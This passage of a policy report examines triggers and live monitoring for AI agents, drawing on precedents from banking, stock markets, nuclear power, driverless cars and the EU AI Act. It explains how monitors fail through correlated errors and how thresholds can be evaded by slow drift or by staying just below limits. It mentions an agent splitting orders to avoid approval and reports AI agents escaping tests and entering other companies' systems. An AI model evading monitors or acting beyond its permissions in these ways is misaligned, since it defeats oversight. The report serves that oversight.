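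Those people may also stop paying attention. Even on test sets, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were false, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026). The share should be higher in everyday use if harm is rarer there. Roulston and Smith calculated that if people respond less often as false alarms increase, the best threshold lies above C/L, sometimes far above it. With C/L at 1% and fairly tolerant users, the best threshold was about 30%, and raising the threshold to that level cut the average cost by more than half.

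That result depends on forecasters often being confident that an event is coming. Where confident forecasts were rare and users had little tolerance for false alarms, a higher threshold saved less than 5%. Severe AI incidents probably fit this description. If so, an automatic hold of a few minutes would be a better remedy than a higher threshold, because it doesn't depend on users tolerating false alarms.

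### Why a second check helps less than it should

Checking each alarm again can remove many of the false ones. Suppose a second monitor keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 8.6 true alarms and ten false ones remain a day, so 46% are real. But the two monitors together miss about 1.5 harmful runs a day, up from 0.5 with the first alone.

This calculation assumes that the monitors make their mistakes independently. If both are language models, they probably don't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 models from five families. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. If a and b are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation, the share of cases in which both err is

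ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The same equation applies to harmless runs that two monitors both flag. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, it gives the following results:

| Checks | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second monitor, independent errors | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Second monitor, correlation of 0.05 | 8.6 | 167 | 5% |
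| Second monitor, correlation of 0.25 | 8.6 | 796 | 1% |

The last row is an illustration, because the models Gorbett and colleagues tested erred far more often than these monitors do, and the correlation may differ when errors are rare. But even a correlation of 0.05 removes most of the benefit.

Buying the second monitor from another company may help only a little. In one set of comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, that share rose slightly. Adding more monitors doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The best single judge matched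 or outperformed the whole panel.

Errors may also become more correlated over time, since both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that better models make more similar mistakes. Human reviewers may not be independent either, because some cases are hard for everyone, and a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may simply adopt it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a well-known result that separate teams of programmers made correlated errors, and recommends measuring a human reviewer's independence in the same way as a machine's.

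A second check is more likely to be independent if it relies on different evidence. For the purchasing agent, one monitor might read the agent's messages while the other compares bank accounts with the supplier register. A strangely worded email could fool the first monitor but would not affect the second.

### Letting evidence add up

When harm develops over days, the decision to act need not rest on a single observation. For computer intrusions, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. The classic method for accumulating evidence is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends alarms that accumulate evidence in this way for deployed language models, whose behaviour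 can change with updates, new users or new tools.

A CUSUM keeps a running total G that starts at zero. After each new measurement x, it becomes

G = max(0, previous G + x − m − k)

Here m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when G reaches a set threshold h. Because G can't fall below zero, a long quiet period can't offset later high readings.

Suppose the purchasing agent normally makes two unusual payments a day, and the auditor sets k at 1 and h at 8. On a normal day G tends to fall towards zero. If the agent starts making five unusual payments a day, G rises by two a day (5 − 2 − 1) and reaches 8 after about four days. A simpler rule that fired on any day with eight unusual payments would take about a week on average to detect the same change.

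Doubling the height to 16 doubles the delay to about eight days but makes false alarms far rarer. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves, for AI in mobile networks, that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the height. If the agent's unusual payments occur independently at random, the same kind of bound guarantees an average of at least about 450 days before a false alarm at a height of 8, and more than 500 years at 16.

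Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but harm can continue during the longer delay before an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of AI models that estimate patients' medical risks, tested three alarm thresholds. It warns that the one with no false alarms isn't automatically the best, because a degraded model goes on scoring patients until the alarm sounds. Even a four-day delay is far too long for an agent that can empty an account overnight. The CUSUM suits gradual deterioration, but sudden large actions need a separate limit.

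The guarantees also depend on an accurate description of normal behaviour. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how quickly detectors caught a language model starting to make things up. At a 1% false alarm rate, a CUSUM trained on data took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, while one that assumed the wrong statistical pattern took 41. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM caught deliberate drift in only six of 18 conversations with one model and one of 18 with another. The study also found that quality can decline from the first turn, in which case the data used to define normal behaviour already include the decline.

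### Switching on and switching off

If a trigger switches on and off at the same value, small movements around that value will repeatedly impose and lift the restriction. With a threshold of €50,000 a day, a manufacturer whose agent spends €51,000 on Monday, €49,000 on Tuesday and €51,000 on Wednesday would need an approver on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday. The usual solution is to set a lower threshold for switching off. The restriction might start at €50,000 and end only after daily spending has stayed below €35,000 for two weeks. A wider gap between the thresholds means fewer reversals but also longer restrictions on agents that have done nothing wrong.

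The trigger in this example counts only unapproved spending, which drops to zero once a person has to approve every payment. The trigger would then soon switch off, even though nobody had found out why spending jumped. The condition for switching it off therefore has to use a different measure, such as how many of the agent's proposed payments the approver rejects.

A more cautious design lets software impose restrictions but requires a person to lift them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use this approach in RiskGate, their system for controlling AI agents. Its "Autopilot" can tighten thresholds or shut the agent down, but can't loosen anything. They reason that a wrongful block is harmful but reversible, whereas losses from fraud or leaked data may be permanent. They concede that the Autopilot can't undo its own excessive restrictions.

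### Thresholds that adjust themselves

RiskGate is also an example of an adaptive threshold. In principle, it allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds the estimated hidden risk by a safety margin. The hidden risk has three parts:

- Drift is a change in the agent's habits. RiskGate compares the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls with a record of normal behaviour.
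- Bias is a difference in how often it blocks different groups of people. An alert requires a gap of more than 25 percentage points that is also statistically significant.
- Suspicious sequences are sets of actions that look harmless one by one, such as several transfers to the same account that each stay below an approval limit.

RiskGate runs a series of checks, any of which can block an action, and no later check can reverse a block. It sets its drift thresholds by simulating 5,000 windows of normal behaviour and choosing a value that few of them exceed, so that at most 1% of checks give a false alarm. But it checks at every operation, so a busy agent could still set off false alarms regularly.

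A learning algorithm then chooses among seven or eight candidate thresholds according to how well each has worked. A threshold gains 1.5 points for blocking a harmful action and 0.5 for allowing a harmless one, and loses 1 point for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. These scores favour leniency, although Marín and Chaudhary describe the design as conservative. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, blocking it scores 3.5p − 2 on average and allowing it scores 0.5 − 1.5p, so blocking is better only when p is above 50%. That may suit a shop that wants to avoid turning away customers, but it is 250 times the 0.2% threshold for the billion-dollar loss.

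Marín and Chaudhary report no measured tests, only two worked examples with assumed numbers. In the first, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each below a $5,000 limit. The drift measure reaches only about 2% of its threshold, but the sequence check blocks the fifth transfer. By then the attacker has moved $19,200, although the sequence rule as written already applied to the third transfer. In the second, an agent that screens loan applications gradually starts blocking more people from a minority group. The Autopilot intervenes at application 300, while an ordinary statistical test would have triggered at about application 408. These examples show how the parts fit together, but not how often RiskGate would miss an attack or stop a legitimate payment.

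*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) instead proposes giving each proposed action a probability of breaking a policy, based partly on what the agent has already done. A regulator could compare that probability directly with C/L, but the comparison would only be as good as the probabilities, and the paper lists calibrating them as an open problem.

### Could an operator shift the threshold?

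An operator could shift many adaptive thresholds by changing a system's behavior gradually. Suppose the purchasing agent's limit is 150% of its average daily spending over the previous 30 days. If the manufacturer raises spending by 1% a day, each day's total is only about 16% above the recent average, so the trigger never fires, even though spending doubles in ten weeks and grows tenfold in under eight months.

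More sophisticated methods can have the same weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a CUSUM for networks of AI agents that adjusts its alarm height to keep the false alarm rate at a chosen level. Its false alarm guarantee assumes that the agents' behaviour has not yet drifted. If behaviour worsens slowly enough, such a method may treat the extra alarms as false and raise the height.

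RiskGate's rule against automatic loosening blocks the most direct way to weaken the threshold, but its learning algorithm can still move to a looser one over time. The algorithm learns from later verdicts on whether each alarm was justified, and human analysts supply some of those verdicts. If the analysts work for the operator, they could label true alarms as false until the algorithm raises the threshold. Marín and Chaudhary also acknowledge that an attacker who understands the drift thresholds could stay just below them.

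A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because a growing business will eventually exceed it for innocent reasons. Combining the two is probably the most practical answer. The threshold could adapt within a fixed range, with a ceiling that only the regulator can raise. The auditor could compare current behaviour with both last month's and a stored record from the last approved period.

### Staying just below the line

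An operator that can't move a threshold can still change its behaviour to stay under it. A measure becomes less informative once money depends on it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Economists look for this effect by checking for "bunching", an unusual cluster of cases on the favourable side of a threshold. They estimate how many cases would lie near the threshold without manipulation, then compare this with the actual count. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which examines whether money launderers know the values at which banks' alerts fire, lists earlier studies of bunching in taxation, insurance, fuel economy and mortgages.

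*Discretion at the Margin* (2026), for example, examined the estimated values of Colombian public contracts around two thresholds where the purchasing rules change. The number of contracts was flat or fell smoothly until about 5% below each threshold, then rose sharply before collapsing just above it. In that last 5%, the excess over that trend made up 86% of contracts at the lower threshold and 63% at the higher one. Excluding contracts valued exactly at the threshold, which the law allows, the shares were still 82% and 59%.

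The buyers there were public bodies, and the evidence on firms is more mixed. *Adults in the room?* (2023) cites research in which companies managed their reported size to avoid audits or disclosure, but it found no bunching in its own data on small firms that could opt out of an audit. The difference may be that an official can choose the estimated value of a contract, while a firm has less freedom over its revenue. If so, AI triggers are most vulnerable to manipulation where the company produces the number itself, for example by estimating its training compute or deciding what counts as one step.

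An agent might learn to avoid a threshold without anyone telling it to. If approvals slow down the purchasing agent and its developer rewards speed, splitting a €60,000 order across two days is an obvious way to avoid the delay.

Regulators can also look for bunching. Many daily totals between €49,000 and €50,000 would be a good reason to inspect the manufacturer, though regulators would need many days of data to be sure. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to game, but honest firms would no longer know what the rule requires. A better option is to remove the sudden jump in duties that makes bunching worthwhile. For example, a person might have to approve one payment in 50 once daily spending reaches €30,000, one in five at €45,000 and all of them at €60,000. The manufacturer would then gain much less by stopping just short of any of these figures.

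## How have triggers and live surveillance worked in other industries?

Banks, stock exchanges, nuclear plants and driverless cars have operated under triggers or close surveillance for years, some for more than three decades. None of them is quite like an AI agent, but their rules, unlike the AI proposals, have been tested in crises.

### Banks: firm consequences, late measurements

After the American savings bank failures of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, under which a bank's capital determines what regulators must do. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets out the capital tiers in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), which it has since amended. The table gives two of the main ratios. The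 first counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, and the second, the leverage ratio, treats all assets alike.

| Category | Capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Possible limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Closer monitoring, a recovery plan within 45 days, limits on growth and payouts |
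| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay as well |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used; the test is tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Limits on activities as well, and generally closure within 90 days |

A bank is undercapitalised if it falls short on any one capital ratio. The law treats the bank as notified of this on the day its quarterly report is due, so the first restrictions begin automatically. If the bank does not file an acceptable recovery plan, it becomes subject to the rules for the next category down.

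The 2008 financial crisis was the first severe test of these thresholds. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 were still open and out of trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold first. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had crossed a threshold and 29.1% for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower for the first group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

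The main problem was that capital falls late, when a bank recognises a loss, and by then its loans have often been going bad for some time. At the end of 2006, bad loans made up 1.07% of assets at the banks that later failed and 0.58% at their healthy peers. By early 2008 the figures were 4.5% and 1.25%, and most of the failures were still a year or more away. GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in 1991, the year Congress passed the law.

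Watch lists were a better warning of bank failure than capital ratios. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But a listing did not oblige regulators to act. Mandatory action depended on capital ratios, which were a later signal. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold.

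Failure counts understate what the triggers achieve. Officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay well clear of the thresholds, and those banks may never appear in a study of failures. The 90-day deadline also gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids, and it helps state regulators who are under pressure to keep a bank open. *Fixing prompt corrective action* is more critical, citing studies in which failed banks had proportionally larger losses on average under the system than before it. The severity of the 2008 crisis could explain some of that difference.

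The same weakness appeared in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed despite having strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that their assets had grown by 198% and 134% between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33% for similar banks. Supervisors had raised concerns since 2018. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed, GAO reported. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from the bank in a single day, too quickly for any quarterly ratio to detect.

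GAO wants triggers based on other signs, such as concentrated lending or poor management. In 2011 it asked regulators to consider them, and in 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring them. Congress had not acted by February 2026. According to GAO, a separate rule on early intervention that was supposed to take effect in 2012 was still unfinished in November 2024.

For AI, reported incidents are much like bank capital, a late sign of trouble, while failed tests and falling override rates are more like bad loans, which show up earlier. Experience with banks suggests attaching a mandatory step to the early signs too, even a small one such as an outside inspection, and keeping the severe steps as a backstop.

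### Stock markets: halting trade within seconds

American stock exchanges can act much faster. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from trading firms, describes how they halt trading. Every second, a central system compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends the trading day.

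The exchanges took more than 20 years to reach these numbers. They introduced halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, and set the first threshold at 250 points, which was then a fall of 12%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points by the first halt, in October 1997, but that was a fall of only 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the market hit the second threshold and closed for the day.

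The exchanges switched their halt thresholds from points to percentages in 1998, starting at 10%. That threshold proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. The current levels date from 2012. AI thresholds written in dollars or training compute will become outdated as the point thresholds did, unless the rule includes a way to update them.

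In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the 7% threshold triggered four trading halts in ten days. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading on time, and prices swung less after trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. However, the group was judging its members' own rules, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the halts.

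The connections between markets were weaker. The Chicago futures exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff had to halt trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts changed hands during the delays. Options exchanges had to cancel roughly 5,000 trades made after the halts. An agent that works through several companies' systems would pose the same problem, because stopping it in one place might leave it active in another.

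China's experience was much worse. At the start of January 2016, it began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and closing the market for the day when the index moved 7%. On 4 January the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* The German broadcaster DW reported that on 7 January the index reached the 7% threshold one minute after trading resumed. The day's trading had lasted less than half an hour, including the halt.

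China's regulator withdrew the circuit breaker that evening. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported that the regulator denied the halts were the main cause of the slump but said their negative effect had outweighed the positive one. The regulator also acknowledged that the mechanism had amplified volatility, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. China's thresholds were low and close together, the two faults that American officials had found in their own design after 1997.

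### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The prospect of a trading halt can cause the panic that the halt is meant to stop. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, holding shares becomes riskier, so some investors sell early, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a halt and found this effect. They then examined S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicted, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased as the market neared a threshold. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect for limits on individual share prices. By one measure, the pull of a share's upper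 price limit grew six-fold when the whole market came within 3% of a halt, but this evidence came from only a small group of shares.

The exchanges dispute that traders rush to sell before a halt. On the four halt days in March 2020, the index fell to lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close. The MWCB Working Group argues that prices therefore settled at levels unrelated to the 7% and 13% thresholds. This is weak evidence, because a rush to sell before a halt need not leave the price at the threshold afterwards. The fall on 11 March is better evidence, because it stopped at 6.07%, short of the 7% that triggers a halt. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the March halts.

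Both sides may be right, but about different markets. The effect is hard to isolate in American data because falling markets are usually volatile anyway, but China's one-minute plunge is difficult to explain without it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The effect should be stronger where a threshold is close to ordinary daily movements and crossing it has severe consequences. Chen recommends wider thresholds in volatile markets. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen also recommends triggers based on direct signs of disorderly trading as well as on price.

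Companies that use AI could face a similar temptation. If reaching €50,000 froze all the purchasing agent's payments for a day, the manufacturer might rush its urgent invoices through at €45,000, with less checking than usual. Requiring human approval gives it less reason to rush, because payments can still go out.

### Nuclear power: coloured indicators and inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a graded system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000. Plant operators report performance indicators every quarter, and each is rated green, white, yellow or red. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. More than three turns it white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red.

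Inspection findings get colours too, generally according to how much a fault raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. A published table, the action matrix, sets the level of scrutiny for each combination of colours. A single white result leads to an extra inspection, and several worse results lead to a much broader inspection. A plant in the last column is not allowed to operate.

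The commission has also long kept resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each site. They can enter the control room unannounced and see maintenance problems that no indicator covers. These inspectors are one of the closest precedents for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies.

Performance indicators and resident inspectors can both miss something serious. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's indicators had been green, and the resident inspectors had not recognised the danger. The discovery came from an inspection that the commission had called for after other reactors developed cracks. In effect, incidents elsewhere were a better trigger than the plant's own indicators. An AI regulator could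 similarly require checks of every agent built on a model after one of them fails.

The nuclear system depends on probabilities that engineers calculate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Simon Fraser University's *What Should Governments Do?*, the companion website to a book on AI regulation, suggests a similar test for AI: the probability of losing control must be below a set figure. Engineers have decades of data on valves, but nobody has comparable data on how often highly autonomous agents escape control, so any figure for that probability would look more exact than the evidence justifies.

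### Securities surveillance: a complete record, a day later

American regulators also took a long time to reconstruct the few minutes of trading in the flash crash from scattered records. One of the reforms that followed was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that records the origin of each order for shares or options, every change to it, and its execution or cancellation. It takes in hundreds of billions of records on a busy day.

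The Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders and trades in US stocks and options, took twelve years to complete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019, brokers began reporting in 2020, and the system was complete in 2024. By then it cost more than $200 million a year to run, several times what the 2016 plan had estimated.

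The audit trail does not work in real time, because firms have until 8 a.m. the next trading day to send their records, and correcting errors takes several more days. Regulators can use it to find out who manipulated a price, but not to stop the manipulation while it happens. The trading halts need only one index value a second. An AI regulator that wants to intervene quickly may likewise do better with a few live measurements than with a complete copy of every agent's log.

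Arguments over cost and privacy have continued. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to submit customers' names, addresses and birth years, and a federal appeals court set aside the agency's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the database's costs. A similar database for AI agents would also hold business secrets and private messages, so its designers would need to decide early who pays and what data to leave out.

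### Driverless cars: the nearest case

A driverless car is a highly autonomous AI system that operates among people who never agreed to use it. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Companies originally had to report serious crashes within one day of learning of them. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline to five days.

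A short reporting deadline is of limited use if the report leaves out the main fact. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise filed its federal report on time but did not mention the dragging.

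California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the day after the crash. The department said the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The department received a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

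The crash lasted seconds, and the car recorded it. Most of the delay occurred because the regulator relied on the company to choose and explain the evidence. A rule requiring the raw recording to be sent to the regulator automatically after any injury would have removed much of that reliance, though someone would still have had to watch the whole recording.

China has gone further in this direction. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued trial guidelines that call for driverless vehicles in commercial transport to send key operating data in real time to both the operator and the local transport authority. Vehicles must also keep a record of at least the 90 seconds before an accident or a failure of the driving system. However, a live feed helps only if the authority has staff or software that can recognise a problem, and the power to stop the vehicle.

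Under a 2024 California law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a driverless-car company an electronic message marking out an area, such as one around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. The two-minute rule is a good model for AI agents because it specifies the signal, the deadline and the action, and it leaves the rest of the fleet running.

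Britain's approach to self-driving cars has concentrated on responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility shifts to the company behind the system. A 2018 law has insurers compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Interface would apply the same principle to AI agents, so that liability moves towards the developer as the user's control shrinks. It also points out that a car returning control to a person must give them enough warning to take it. An agent that asks for approval seconds before a deadline would fail that test. The British government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how it works.

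Driverless cars also show dynamic certification in practice. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. When it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so Cruise could still gather evidence at a lower level of autonomy. Bakirtzis and colleagues describe a longer sequence for their imagined delivery robot. Engineers first write a formal model of what the robot should do, which can reveal conflicts such as the one between speed and safety in crowds. They then test the robot in simulation and in a closed-off area, where they create situations in which it is likely to fail. The robot enters ordinary streets only after these tests. An agent that handles payments could similarly start with simulated suppliers, progress to small sums, and move back a stage if its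 record worsened.

### What would carry over to AI?

The American trading halts have the best record of these triggers, and their design explains much of it. An index provider calculates the number that triggers a halt, so no trading firm reports its own. Everyone knows the consequence in advance, and it is usually a 15-minute halt, short enough to make a false alarm tolerable. The exchanges also rehearse, with their data systems running four tests a year. After March 2020, the MWCB Working Group recommended that designated trading firms take part in at least one. An emergency stop for AI agents would need the same practice, especially if several companies had to act together.

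The trading halts also improved because the exchanges, with the SEC's approval, kept changing them when events showed that a threshold was wrong. Bank regulators have known for more than 30 years that their trigger fires late, yet they still base it on capital. An AI rule will probably start with poor thresholds, so the procedure for revising them may matter as much as their initial values.

AI has no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio. Although the ratio lags events, it measures something directly relevant, the size of the loss a bank can absorb, and accountants largely agree on how to calculate it. A proposal on Simon Fraser University's website would use a combination of capability, autonomy, scale and access to outside systems, and compares this with European rules under which a factory's duties depend on the amount of dangerous chemicals on site. But autonomy is harder to measure consistently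 than an amount of chemicals, because two evaluators can give the same agent different scores.

AI failures may also develop much faster. Most of the failed banks deteriorated over months or years, and even Silicon Valley Bank's depositors took a day to withdraw $42 billion. Thousands of copies of an agent can make the same mistake within seconds. Of the systems described here, only the trading halts work automatically at close to that speed, which is possible because shares trade on a small number of exchanges that can all refuse orders. AI agents have no such common gateway. A regulator could require payment networks and cloud companies to serve as gateways, but an agent running on its owner's computers might still keep running.

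## Which triggers does AI law contain, and which are proposed?

AI law already contains several triggers, but most only require a company to report something. The few that could stop a model leave the decision to officials. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems, American lawmakers proposed much stronger triggers, including some for emergency shutdowns and limits on the speed of AI research. None had become law by early December.

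### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for finished AI systems. The rules for models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

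| Condition | Consequence | Who acts | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks and must test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents | Developer, then Commission | Now |
| The Act's scientific panel issues a "qualified alert" about a model | The Commission may evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic risk | Commission | Now |
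| The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | It may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission | Now |
| A serious incident involves a model with systemic risk | The developer reports it "without undue delay" | Developer | Now |
| A serious incident involves a high-risk system | The developer reports it within 15 days, within ten if someone died, or within two if it badly disrupted critical infrastructure | Developer, then national authority | Postponed |
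| A deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or basic rights | The deployer suspends use and informs the developer and the authority | Deployer | Postponed |

The compute trigger is the most complete of these, with a measurement, a threshold, a consequence and an authority. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. If the Commission has designated a model on other grounds, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

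The Act also requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though the Commission judges when that is. It does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than amending the Act itself.

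The Commission's power to restrict a model does not depend on any measured condition. Under the Act, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can order a restriction or recall whenever that is necessary and appropriate. This lets it respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but leaves developers unable to know in advance what would lead to an order.

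Lawyers also disagree about whether this power covers models that are still in testing. The Commission told the news site Tech Policy Press that developers must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the power to restrict a model concerns its availability on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on sale. If an unreleased model attacked a European company during a test in California, the Commission would have no product to withdraw from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees another gap, because a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one.

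Incident reporting has already failed at least once. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. Since August, the Commission has sent developers its first formal requests for information, which ask about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called such requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

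"Without undue delay" doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories promise a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also run lighter tests between full risk assessments, at "trigger points" such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or widening access. These are close to dynamic triggers, but each company chooses its own.

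The deployer's duty to suspend use would work faster than any other provision in the Act, because the deployer need not wait for an authority. However, the duty depends on the deployer noticing a danger and admitting it, and the Act does not set out what must happen before use resumes. The duty also covers only high-risk uses. Buying spare parts is not one of them, so the manufacturer in the running example could leave its purchasing agent on even after December 2027. The duty would apply if the manufacturer used a similar agent to screen job applicants.

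### Do EU laws oblige anyone to act?

Schrepel (2025) argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the EU's digital laws generate plenty of information but rarely require anyone to act on it. He assessed eight EU laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria of adaptivity. About 75% of the laws require someone to collect data on their effects. Only one, the Digital Services Act, requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large online platforms. Two require machine-readable reports. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a mandatory review optional, and in all eight only the Commission can start a revision.

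Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a predetermined threshold is met. Basic principles and liability rules would stay in the main law, while technical thresholds would move to secondary law, which is easier to change.

Schrepel's main concern is whether a law can change itself. The AI Act does better with triggers of the kind described in earlier sections, which change a company's duties while the law stays the same. Developers must notify and report, and deployers will have to suspend use. Once the high-risk rules apply, a national authority that receives an incident report will have seven days to take appropriate measures. The Commission, however, is rarely obliged to act on what it learns about models, because nearly all its powers over them are optional, including those to evaluate, designate and restrict.

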